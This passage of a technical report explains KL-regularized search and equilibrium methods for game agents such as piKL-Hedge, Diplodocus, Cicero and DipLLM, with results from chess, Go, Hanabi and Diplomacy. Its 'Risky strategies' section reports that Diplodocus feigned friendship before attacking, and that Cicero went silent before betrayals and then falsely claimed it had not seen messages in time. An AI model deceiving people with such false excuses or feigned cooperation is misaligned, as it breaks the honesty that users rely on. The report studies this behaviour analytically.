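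In the 44-cent version, the same argument limits the row player to below 50 percent and the column player to between 50 and 91 percent. In each version, these ranges cover only about a fifth of all possible pairs of policies, and the observed pair falls inside them. The logit form is more restrictive because α is its only free parameter, and it fits the same data less well.

### Level-based models and the choice of noise

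Level-based models drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and most researchers assume that it picks an action uniformly at random. A level-1 player responds to level-0 play, a level-2 player responds to level-1 play, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Quantal versions of both models replace exact best responses with softmax responses.

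Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared QRE with four such models on ten datasets of human play. Quantal level-k performed best, and the researchers later described iterative models such as quantal cognitive hierarchy as the state of the art for these games. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Towards a theory of behavioral economics*, which summarizes the study, they credit combining limited reasoning about others with errors that are rarer when they reduce a player's payoff more. The results therefore support QRE's softmax choice rule more than its assumption that players have accurate beliefs. The comparison covers only games played once, and beliefs may be more accurate after practice.

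Cognitive hierarchy and QRE models also overlap. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer connect them by extending QRE so that players can differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs and can underestimate how strongly others respond.

Level-based models still need a description of how people play before they reason strategically. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) found that using simple features of a game's payoffs gave better predictions than assuming uniform play. A reference policy raises the same issue because it describes what a player does when payoffs don't favor any action.

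Uniform noise describes human play less well as the number of actions grows. Suppose a player has one good action and 1,000 bad ones, each worth 0.3 less. At α = 0.1, softmax makes each bad action a twentieth as likely as the good one, but the bad actions together get 98 percent of the probability. People who know the game don't consider most of those actions. Suppose a reference policy learned from their play puts half its probability on the good action and spreads the rest over the bad ones. With the same payoffs and temperature, regularizing toward this reference gives the bad actions less than 5 percent in total.

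Uniform noise also doesn't account for conventions. If two actions are equally good, softmax gives them equal probability, while people may nearly all choose the same one. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention rather than a different solution it found in self-play.

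### How piKL-Hedge works

Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL-Hedge, an algorithm that searches for a regularized equilibrium with a human reference. Hedge is another name for multiplicative weights, and piKL refers to the KL penalty on the policy π. The algorithm handles one-move games with any number of players. An agent can use it in a longer game by treating the current turn as a one-move game and estimating the value of each position that could follow. All the rounds below run inside the program before it makes a real move.

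1. A neural network learns to predict human moves from records of human games. This is called imitation learning, and the resulting policy becomes the reference ρ.
2. Each player's payoff becomes its ordinary payoff minus α KL(π‖ρ).
3. After t simulated rounds, the algorithm calculates q̄(a), the average payoff that action a would have earned against the other players' actions so far. The player's next policy is

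   π(a) ∝ exp(w [log ρ(a) + q̄(a)/α]), with w = tαη/(1 + tαη),

   where η is the learning rate.
4. Every player samples an action from its policy, and the algorithm updates the average payoffs.
5. After the last round, the algorithm averages each player's policies over all rounds. The agent plays according to its own average.

The weight w starts at zero, which makes the first policy uniform, and approaches one. At w = 1, the formula is the reference-weighted softmax response to the other players' past actions. In the long run, piKL-Hedge therefore closely resembles stochastic fictitious play with a human policy in place of the uniform reference.

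Suppose the row player in the two-by-two game has the reference (0.9, 0.1), with α = 1 and η = 0.1, and the column player chooses its first action in 2 of the first 10 rounds. The row player's first action would then have earned an average of 1 less per round than its second. Subtracting this difference from the reference's log odds of 2.20 gives 1.20. Multiplying by the weight after 10 rounds, 0.5, gives log odds of 0.60, or a probability of 0.65 for the first action. If the column player kept the same frequencies, this probability would rise to 0.75 after 100 rounds and eventually to 0.77. But the column player also adjusts. If it uses a uniform reference and the same temperature, the average policies approach the equilibrium calculated earlier for this case, (0.731, 0.160).

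### Two theorems and the Blotto example

A player who uses piKL-Hedge with a small enough learning rate has regret in penalized payoffs that grows only as log T over T rounds, whatever the other players do. Jacob and colleagues derive two theorems from this result. The first limits how far the average policy π̄ can move from the reference:

KL(π̄‖ρ) ≤ (1/α)(R/T + D),

where R is the regret after T rounds and D is an upper bound on the player's payoffs when the lowest possible payoff is zero. Since R/T goes to zero, the limit on the distance approaches D/α. The theorem holds for any number of players and any payoffs.

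This bound is very loose at the temperatures used in practice. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 10, which a policy would reach by always playing an action that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the reference policy. At α = 0.001 the bound is 1,000, which rules out almost no policies. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the agent still plays like a person at these temperatures.

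The second theorem shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to the regularized equilibrium, and neither player can gain more than αβ in the original game by deviating from it. Here β is the largest value of log(1/ρ(a)) over both players' actions, so this is the bound derived earlier for any regularized equilibrium. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent instead covers the current policies. The second theorem doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy, where piKL-Hedge still has low regret but may not converge to a regularized equilibrium.

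Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a version of Colonel Blotto in which two players each divide 10 coins among three fields, so each has 66 possible allocations. Whoever puts more coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins more fields wins the game. The researchers used a uniform reference for simplicity. As α rose, the average policies moved closer to uniform and became more exploitable. The second theorem limits each player's possible gain to α log 66, or about 4.2α, so the gain stays below 0.042 when α is 0.01.

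### Tree search with the penalty reversed

Chess and Go have no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so programs can use Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeatedly simulates a line of play from the current position. At each position along the way, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c ρ(a) √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, ρ(a) is its probability under a policy network, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The program then plays each move with probability proportional to n(a).

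Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that this procedure approximately solves a KL-regularized problem. Each try lowers a move's score, so the search turns to other moves until the scores of the moves it uses are about equal. Writing n(a) as Nπ(a) and ignoring the 1 in the denominator, this means that

Q(a) + (c/√N) ρ(a)/π(a)

is the same for all of these moves. The policy that maximizes Σ π(a) Q(a) − α KL(ρ‖π) satisfies exactly this condition when α = c/√N. Ordinary tree search therefore already contains a penalty toward its policy network, and the penalty weakens as the search runs longer. If the network has learned from human games, the search stays close to human play.

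Tree search penalizes KL(ρ‖π), while piKL-Hedge penalizes KL(π‖ρ). Under the tree search penalty, a bad move's probability falls only in inverse proportion to its disadvantage, not exponentially. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 and 0, with a reference probability of 0.1 on the better one, piKL-Hedge's penalty raises that probability to more than 0.999 at α = 0.1, while the reversed penalty raises it only to 0.91. Tree search therefore keeps more of the reference policy's behavior, including its mistakes. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty was not critical for their purposes, and they chose KL(π‖ρ) because it made the theory and implementation easier.

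### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, networks that other researchers had trained to predict the moves of online players at particular ratings. For Go, they trained their own network on professional games. They then compared the move the human player made to each network's most likely move, both without search and with a search of 50 simulations per move.

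| Players | Accuracy of imitation alone | Best accuracy with search | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 5 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 5 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 2 |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 2 |

The gains are small but large compared with the standard errors of about 0.1 points. Search also made the agents much stronger. With c = 2, the chess agent scored 88 percent against the network for 1900-rated players, and the Go agent scored 88 percent against imitation alone. Lowering c to 0.5 raised these scores to 94 and 96 percent, but accuracy fell below that of imitation alone, to 52.4 percent in chess and 57.1 percent in Go.

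Search probably improves predictions because people plan ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves captures that planning poorly. Search helped more with stronger players, and generally more in games with more thinking time. For 1900-rated players, the gain grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games, where the estimates are noisier. Playing strength alone doesn't produce the improvement. KataGo, a strong Go program trained without human games, matched professionals' moves at most 43 percent of the time.

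An earlier study by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who created Maia, found that search made predictions worse, but they used the settings of a standard chess engine. The improvement therefore depends on a strong enough penalty. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their agents against people, so the win rates show that the agents are stronger than the imitation networks, but not that they are as strong as the players they imitate.

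### No-press Diplomacy

The agent piKL-HedgeBot plays no-press Diplomacy, the version of the game without communication. On each turn, it samples up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players from a policy network trained on human games. An action is a full set of orders for a player's units. A value network estimates how good the resulting positions are for each player, and piKL-Hedge runs for 512 rounds on the resulting one-move game. The agent cannot choose an action outside the samples, however good, so the human policy restricts it even when α is zero.

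Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy in predicting individual units' orders in 226 human games, and measured strength by having one agent play against six copies of the imitation policy. The scoring system divides 100 percent among the players in proportion to the squares of their supply-center counts, so seven equally strong players would average 14.3 percent.

| Agent | Average score against six imitation policies |
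|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot, α = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, α = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, α = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, α = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge without a penalty | 46.5% |

At α = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy did, and the researchers report that it scored 1.4 times as high. At α = 0.001, they report that it scored about 5 percent higher than unregularized search and predicted orders 6 percent more accurately. The detailed scores differ by about 6 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. Two earlier agents trained mainly through self-play predicted human orders much less accurately, at 29.1 and 37.8 percent.

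The penalty can raise an agent's score in the original game, probably because it helps the agent predict its opponents. Unregularized search computes an equilibrium among players who ignore human habits, and a general-sum game can have many such equilibria. The penalty also applies to the simulated opponents, so the agent prepares for players who resemble the ones it meets. In these tests, all six opponents were imitation policies, which favors an agent that expects human-like play.

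The advantage was smaller against varied opponents. When the researchers drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, piKL-HedgeBot with α = 0.001 averaged 32.9 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for an unregularized search agent using the same networks. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. At α = 0.1, the agent averaged 15.6 percent in a similar pool. A temperature that reproduces human play well is therefore not necessarily the best one for winning. The later Diplomacy agents Diplodocus and Cicero build on the same method.

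### Search in Hanabi

Hanabi tests human-like play more directly because it is fully cooperative. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they must play cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays loses all its points. Experienced players rely on conventions about what a hint means, so an agent with unfamiliar conventions is a poor partner for them even if it plays very well with copies of itself.

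Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform. Their agent estimates the value of each action by simulating the rest of the game with the imitation policy for both players, then chooses an action from the reference-weighted softmax. Action values have a much wider range in Hanabi than in Diplomacy, so the useful temperatures are higher. The table shows results for games in which both players search and sample from their policies.

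| Agent | Accuracy on human moves | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| Search, α = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search, α = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

With α = 10, the agent matched the accuracy of imitation and scored 15.2. Imitation alone does badly partly because sampling from its policy occasionally produces disastrous moves. Always choosing the most likely action instead raises imitation's score to 19.7. The search mostly removes the disastrous moves, because their estimated values are far below those of the alternatives.

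Search with a moderate penalty also beat search without one. Each player's search assumes that the partner follows the imitation policy, which is false when the partner searches too. The penalty keeps both players close to that policy, so the assumption remains a reasonable approximation.

### Hanabi with human partners

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended this work to piKL3, an agent built in three steps to play with human partners.

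1. The researchers generate 250,000 games with regularized search at a range of temperatures, always using the original imitation policy as the reference. A new network learns from these games to imitate players of different strengths, with lower temperatures standing for stronger players.
2. A second network learns through reinforcement learning to be a good partner for the first. It chooses the action with the highest value of Q(a) + α log ρ(a), where ρ is the imitation policy and α = 0.1. This favors familiar actions when several have similar values, without randomizing.
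3. During play, the agent searches with α = 2 and uses the second network as its reference. The high temperature keeps it close to that network unless an action looks much worse than the others, which can happen when a person does something the network never saw in training.

The researchers compared piKL3 with an agent trained without a penalty to be the best partner for the plain imitation policy. Such an agent can learn to exploit quirks of the imitation policy that real people don't share.

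In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the unregularized agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. They averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the unregularized agent and 14.5 with the experts. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the experts. However, the standard errors of those two averages are about 1.3 and 1.5 points, so even this difference is uncertain if the averages are treated as independent.

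The ranking also depended on skill. The 14 self-described experts averaged 23.1 points with a human expert and 19.3 with piKL3. Experts tend to know the same few sets of conventions, while the training games came from a platform with a broader mix of players. Both agents averaged about 23 points with the simulated partners from their training but scored much lower with people.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. With piKL3, they averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and reached the maximum score in 32 percent of them. With the unregularized agent, they averaged 21.2 points over 111 games and reached the maximum in 23 percent. Both differences favor piKL3, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.097 for the average score and p = 0.058 for perfect games).

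Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games to test the three steps separately, so the experiments don't show how much each penalty contributed. The method also needs a large dataset of human play, which many cooperative tasks lack.

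## The Diplomacy agents

Diplomacy is set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control one power and compete for 34 supply centers, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Each player starts with three or four centers and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center. Every turn, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, convoy an army across water, or support another unit, even one that belongs to another player. A unit can't push out another without support, so players who want to expand usually need a neighbor's help. But only one player can win, so any alliance may end in betrayal.

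In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn, and their promises aren't binding. In no-press Diplomacy they can't talk, but they can signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit that nobody is attacking. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of orders.

### Why self-play alone failed with people

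In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a Nash policy doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. An agent can therefore learn entirely from games against itself. Self-play alone doesn't work when players need to cooperate, because the agent's partners may follow different conventions. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose the first action, 1.2 each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Learners that start from uniform policies move toward the second action and end up earning about 1.2 each. If people choose the first action 90 percent of the time, an agent that always plays the second averages 0.12 with them, compared with 0.9 if it always played the first.

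DORA, an agent that Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta AI introduced in 2021, learned no-press Diplomacy without human games. On each turn, it searches for an approximate equilibrium of the one-turn game, much as piKL-HedgeBot does but without a human reference, and trains its policy and value networks on the result. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with six human-like agents. In a later tournament with people, it averaged 13 percent of the points, slightly below an equal share of 14.3 percent, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

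Three expert players who reviewed DORA's tournament games criticized it for attacking too many neighbors at once and for cooperating badly. One noted that DORA seemed to expect opponents always to play their best move and didn't allow for players who retaliate out of spite. Problems with cooperation also arise between agents. Two agents that are trained separately and equally well can each look very weak among copies of the other, because they have settled on incompatible equilibria.

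Starting from human play doesn't solve the problem either. The agent DNVI trains much like DORA, but its networks first learn to imitate people. In a pool of other agents, DNVI scored 15 percent, compared with 13 percent for DORA. Its play drifted away from human play as training continued, because nothing penalized it for departing from a human reference policy.

### A distribution of player types

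The search algorithm piKL-Hedge, described in the previous section, adds such a penalty, with the same temperature α throughout. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single temperature with a probability distribution and called the result DiL-piKL, for distributional lambda piKL (this report writes their λ as α). In each simulated round, every player draws a temperature from the distribution, then samples an action from its piKL-Hedge policy for that temperature.

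Each temperature α corresponds to a type of player. The higher α is, the more the player follows human habits rather than maximizing its score. Players in the simulated game don't know each other's types.

Mixing types gives bad moves more probability than a single softmax would, which allows for a few players who make large mistakes even when most don't. Suppose the reference gives two actions equal probability, and half the players have α = 0.1 and half have α = 0.0001. If one action is worse by 0.05, the population plays it 19 percent of the time, as would a single type with α = 0.034. If the difference is 0.2, the mixed population plays the worse action 6 percent of the time, while the single type plays it 0.3 percent.

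During search, the agent models every player, including itself, as drawing α from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. It then chooses its real orders from the policy of the α = 0.0001 type alone, so it plays differently from the population it models. At this temperature, an advantage of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of the score, multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000, compared with 1.01 at α = 0.1.

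The agent's play is closer to a best response against a population that makes human-like errors than to a reference-weighted QRE. It would play its part of such a QRE if all players had the same temperature and the search converged. The simulated opponents respond to the average over all the agent's possible types, because real opponents don't know that they face the type with the lowest temperature. On the first turn, the agent instead plays at α = 0.01 and models the others with temperatures from 0.01 to about 0.32, which makes its openings more varied and human-like.

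### Training Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus, an agent that used DiL-piKL in both training and play. They first trained an imitation policy on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the higher-rated half of players. This policy served as the reference and as the starting point for self-play. On each turn of self-play, the search considered up to 50 sets of orders per player and ran for 256 rounds. They trained the value network to predict the payoffs that the search computed, and trained the policy network to predict the policy of a randomly chosen type so that the policy network would propose both ordinary human moves and stronger ones.

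The reference policy and the distribution of temperatures stayed fixed throughout training. By the earlier test for training recipes, the training therefore targets a regularized equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium, as the researchers intended. They trained two versions of Diplodocus, each with two types. Diplodocus-Low used temperatures of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1.

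During play, the search considers up to 30 of the policy network's most likely sets of orders for each player. Replacing ordinary Hedge with DiL-piKL in this search made little difference to the agent's score when its networks had only imitated people, but it helped greatly when they came from self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to the value network. An imitation policy often blunders, so a value network trained on its games underrates defensive positions that hold only with accurate play. Self-play with DiL-piKL trains the value network on games with fewer blunders.

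### Theorems and practice

The first theorem about DiL-piKL extends piKL-Hedge's regret guarantee to each type of player, again for any number of players. After T rounds, the regret is at most about W² log T/(2α) plus terms that don't grow with T, where W is the largest absolute payoff. For α = 0.0001, payoffs between 0 and 1, and the 256 rounds used in training, this comes to about 28,000. The bound has no force at these settings, since a player can lose little more than 1 per round, or about 256 in total.

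A second form of the theorem is better for low temperatures. With the best constant step size and 50 actions, it limits regret to about 0.12 per round, but an average player's whole score is only 0.143. The proof also assumes a constant step size, whereas the experiments used one that changed with the number of rounds and the spread of observed payoffs.

The second theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games, where the current policies of all types converge with probability one to the unique equilibrium of the regularized game, even though each player sees only the opponent's sampled actions. This strengthens the earlier result for piKL-Hedge, which concerned average policies. Neither result extends to seven-player Diplomacy, so the evidence for Diplodocus comes from experiments.

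### The no-press tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, learned to play an approximate best response to the imitation policy. This is one extreme of the method, where α is 0 for the agent and extremely high for everyone else.

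The table also gives each agent's score in a separate test against a pool of other programs. The margins are one standard error. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and the starting country.

| Player | Rank among 43 | Score with people | Games with people | Score in agent pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 | 28% ± 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 | – |
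| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 | 13% ± 1 |

The two Diplodocus versions averaged about 26.5 percent over 100 games, nearly twice an equal share, which is strong evidence that they were better than the average participant. But the results don't show whether they were better or worse than the best people or BRBot. The difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot was 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that Diplodocus played at least at the level of the experts in this group.

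The agent pool separates Diplodocus from BRBot much more clearly. However, five of the eight baseline programs used DiL-piKL with human references, so the opponents resembled the population Diplodocus was trained against.

Games in the tournament were supposed to end at random, with a 20 percent chance at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and 40 percent after that, but the contractor who ran them ended too many of the first 80 or so between 1909 and 1911. The human players had been told the intended schedule and the agents had trained on it, so both planned for longer games than they sometimes got.

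The three experts who criticized DORA reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. Each expert saw different games, seven per agent, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well the agents' policy networks predicted human orders in about 630 games not used to train the imitation policy. As training went on, DORA's and DNVI's accuracy moved away from the imitation policy's. Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy high while its score against six human-like search agents rose substantially. Because the policy network learns from all types of player, these results show that Diplodocus kept a good model of human play, but not that its own low-temperature moves were human-like.

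### How Cicero plans with dialogue

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to the full game with an agent called Cicero. Cicero combines a planning module based on piKL with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model further trained on human games containing about 12.9 million messages.

In Cicero, the reference policy depends on the conversation as well as the board. If England promises to retreat, an imitation model trained on human games predicts that a retreat is more likely, and the planner starts from this prediction. The payoff term then lowers the probability of a promised move when the player would gain by breaking the promise, without the planner trying to detect lies directly. Suppose the promise raises the reference probability of a retreat to 95 percent, but attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England. At α = 0.03,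 the predicted probability of a retreat is 40 percent.

Cicero repeats its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

1. For each other player, it runs DiL-piKL between itself and that player, using references based on the messages the two have exchanged. Policies from self-play stand in for the other five players.
2. Other players may have coordinated in conversations that Cicero can't see. It therefore samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to combinations that players often choose together.
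3. It chooses the action with the highest value of q(a) + α log ρ(a), where α = 0.003 and ρ is the reference policy that takes account of the dialogue.

The last step is deterministic and follows the same rule that the Hanabi agent piKL3 uses while learning to be a good partner. If one action is ten times as likely as another under the reference policy, Cicero chooses the less likely action only if it is worth at least 0.007 more. Cicero uses a higher α to predict other players than to choose its own orders, so dialogue affects its predictions of others more than its own choice. Like Diplodocus, Cicero therefore plays close to a best response to its model of the other players.

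The value network was trained through self-play, but simulating conversations in every game would have taken too much computation. Bakhtin and colleagues instead used one reference policy for the joint actions of all seven players. Suppose two allies attack together half the time and both hold the other half. Separate references for each ally would give a probability of one quarter to each combination, including the two in which one ally attacks alone. A joint reference keeps the coordination that the players' conversations produced, without the need to simulate them.

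The planner also controls what Cicero writes by giving the language model two intended actions. The first is the action Cicero currently plans to play. The second is the action for the recipient that would help Cicero most among those the recipient seems likely to accept. In an expert review of messages from 126 game situations, this method raised the share of messages consistent with Cicero's plan from 83 to 93 percent. Filters then remove generated messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or would lower Cicero's expected score by revealing too much.

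### Cicero's results with people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents didn't know they were playing with an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more.

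Comparing Cicero's score with its opponents' average exaggerates its advantage, because scores in a game add up to 100 percent. When Cicero averages 25.8 percent, the other six players must average 12.4 percent. A player only as strong as its opponents would average 14.3 percent, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

These games don't show how much of the score came from negotiation, because no version of Cicero played the same people without talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied this question, first by running 180 games in which copies of Cicero filled all seven seats. Only three of the copies could communicate. Depending on the game, they could send ordinary messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games.

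The type of message hardly mattered. Compared with random messages, the best alternative added 0.2 supply centers, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero use the same model of the game and make similar predictions, so communication may be less necessary for them than for players who don't know each other.

The researchers then ran 24 games between people and Cicero, with two to four people in each. Cicero won 20 of them. This overstates its advantage over any one person, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. They would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than people did, whichever country it played. The difference between Cicero and people was largest for Austria (7.9 centers to 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

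Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested order that wasn't in its original plan. They also used a program to find messages promising an order that the player then didn't give.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken promises |
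|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. The figures for broken promises are less reliable, because about half of the messages the program flagged weren't broken promises. Attempts to persuade Cicero had low success rates, which fits its design, since a message changes the reference policy but not the payoffs, and Cicero ignores suggestions that would greatly reduce its payoff.

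Distrust of AI may explain part of the difference in persuasion. The participants knew that Cicero was playing and became fairly good at recognizing it by the end of a game. They judged 14.4 percent of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people, although Cicero broke fewer promises than people did. They also admitted lying in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of those to each other. Players in the original league were not told that Cicero was playing, so it may have been more persuasive there.

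The experiments suggest that Cicero won mainly through its choice of orders. Its messages may still have helped, since players in a league may stop cooperating with someone who never answers. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and doesn't model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

### Risky strategies

Training with a human reference didn't make either agent cautious. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, including one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He recalls that Diplodocus, playing Germany, built mainly fleets early in the game, although Germany traditionally relies on armies. This left its border with France weak, but most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was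 no threat to them. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a strong position.

Diplodocus also signaled friendship before an attack. Playing Italy, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centers in Austria, which players often treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units where they needed no help. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked and crippled him.

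At the temperature Diplodocus plays with, the penalty is too weak to prevent such moves. Even if the reference gives a set of orders a probability of one in a million, the penalty for always playing it is only 0.0001 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.0014. An advantage of 0.14 percentage points in expected score outweighs this, provided that the policy network proposes the orders. The human reference has much more influence on the agent's predictions of other players. With a good model of people, the agent can find risks that are safe to take because people rarely punish them, as with the undefended German border.

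The scoring rule also encourages gambles, because scores depend on squared center counts. If the other players share the remaining centers equally, a player with 6 centers scores 22 percent and a player with 12 scores 64 percent. An even chance of ending with 12 centers or none therefore averages 32 percent, more than keeping 6 for certain. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning favors the highest expected reward, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome. Zijlstra says he adopted parts of Diplodocus's style but avoids its full German opening, even though it might raise his average, because he dislikes the risk of throwing away a good game.

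Cicero's risky behavior was in conversation. According to Zijlstra, it often stopped answering a player it was about to betray. It could generate only messages that fit its plan, and the filter rejected these because they would have revealed it. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize and claim not to have seen the message in time, probably because people in the training data write this after a silence. The excuse often worked the first time. Dharna and colleagues describe this as learned behavior, but the silence follows directly from a filter that Cicero's designers added. The apology also shows a gap in the honesty controls, which check messages against Cicero's planned orders but not against earlier events.

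This evidence comes from one player's recollections, and he doesn't say how often each strategy appeared or failed. The expert reviews of Diplodocus offer some support, since one reviewer found that Diplodocus-Low sometimes took too many risks for tournament play.

### Language models without search during play

Both agents search before every turn, which takes a lot of computation, especially when they generate millions of training positions this way. A general language model can instead read a description of the board and write its orders directly. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *DipLLM* that prompting alone works poorly in Diplomacy because the underlying model limits the agent's strategic ability. They instead trained a language model to reproduce the results of a piKL-Hedge search, so that it wouldn't have to search during play.

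Their agent, DipLLM, plays no-press Diplomacy and chooses orders for one unit at a time. With ten units, it makes ten choices among about 26 orders each instead of one choice among 10¹⁴ combinations. Choosing this way could change the policy, because a good order for one unit may depend on orders the agent hasn't chosen yet. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues define the value of an order by combining the values of all possible orders for the remaining units, as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does with later choices. They prove that the separate choices then produce the same joint policy as a single choice among all combinations. In practice, they estimate these values from sampled combinations.

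To create the training data, DipNet, an older imitation agent, played games, and piKL-Hedge estimated the values of possible orders with DipNet as the reference. The language model then learned to imitate the sampled orders, with more weight on those with higher values. The target policy is proportional to ρ(a)^β exp(q(a)), which is the best response under a KL penalty with weight β and an entropy bonus with weight 1 − β. This differs slightly from the usual regularized best response unless β = 1.

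Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM outperformed Cicero in no-press games with 1.5 percent as much training data. Cicero's developers didn't publish the amount of data, so Xu and colleagues estimated it from the number of graphics processors used. In the main comparison, all agents played without search to save time, so DipLLM faced Cicero's trained networks without the search and dialogue that Cicero used in the league.

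DipLLM's convergence theorem closely resembles the one for piKL-Hedge and also covers only two-player zero-sum games. Xu and colleagues rely on earlier agents' success as evidence that the approach carries over to seven players.

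## Language models trained with a KL penalty

Developers of language models often use the same kind of KL penalty that keeps Cicero close to human play. Training is a game, and the results on regularized equilibria may apply, if the reward for a response depends on how another model or another copy of the same model responds. If the reward for each response is fixed, the model has no opponent and there is no equilibrium to reach.

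### One model and a fixed reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The language model then maximizes its expected score minus α times its KL divergence from the model it started as. Its whole response to a prompt counts as one action.

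The scores don't depend on any other player's policy, so this is a one-player problem whose best policy is the reference model's distribution reweighted by exp(score/α). This has the form of a quantal response, but with only one player it isn't a QRE.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward model's scores depend on which responses people compared. A developer who collects new comparisons of the updated language model's responses therefore gets a different reward model. The reward changes between rounds of training, but within each round the language model still maximizes a fixed reward.

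### Preferences that form a cycle

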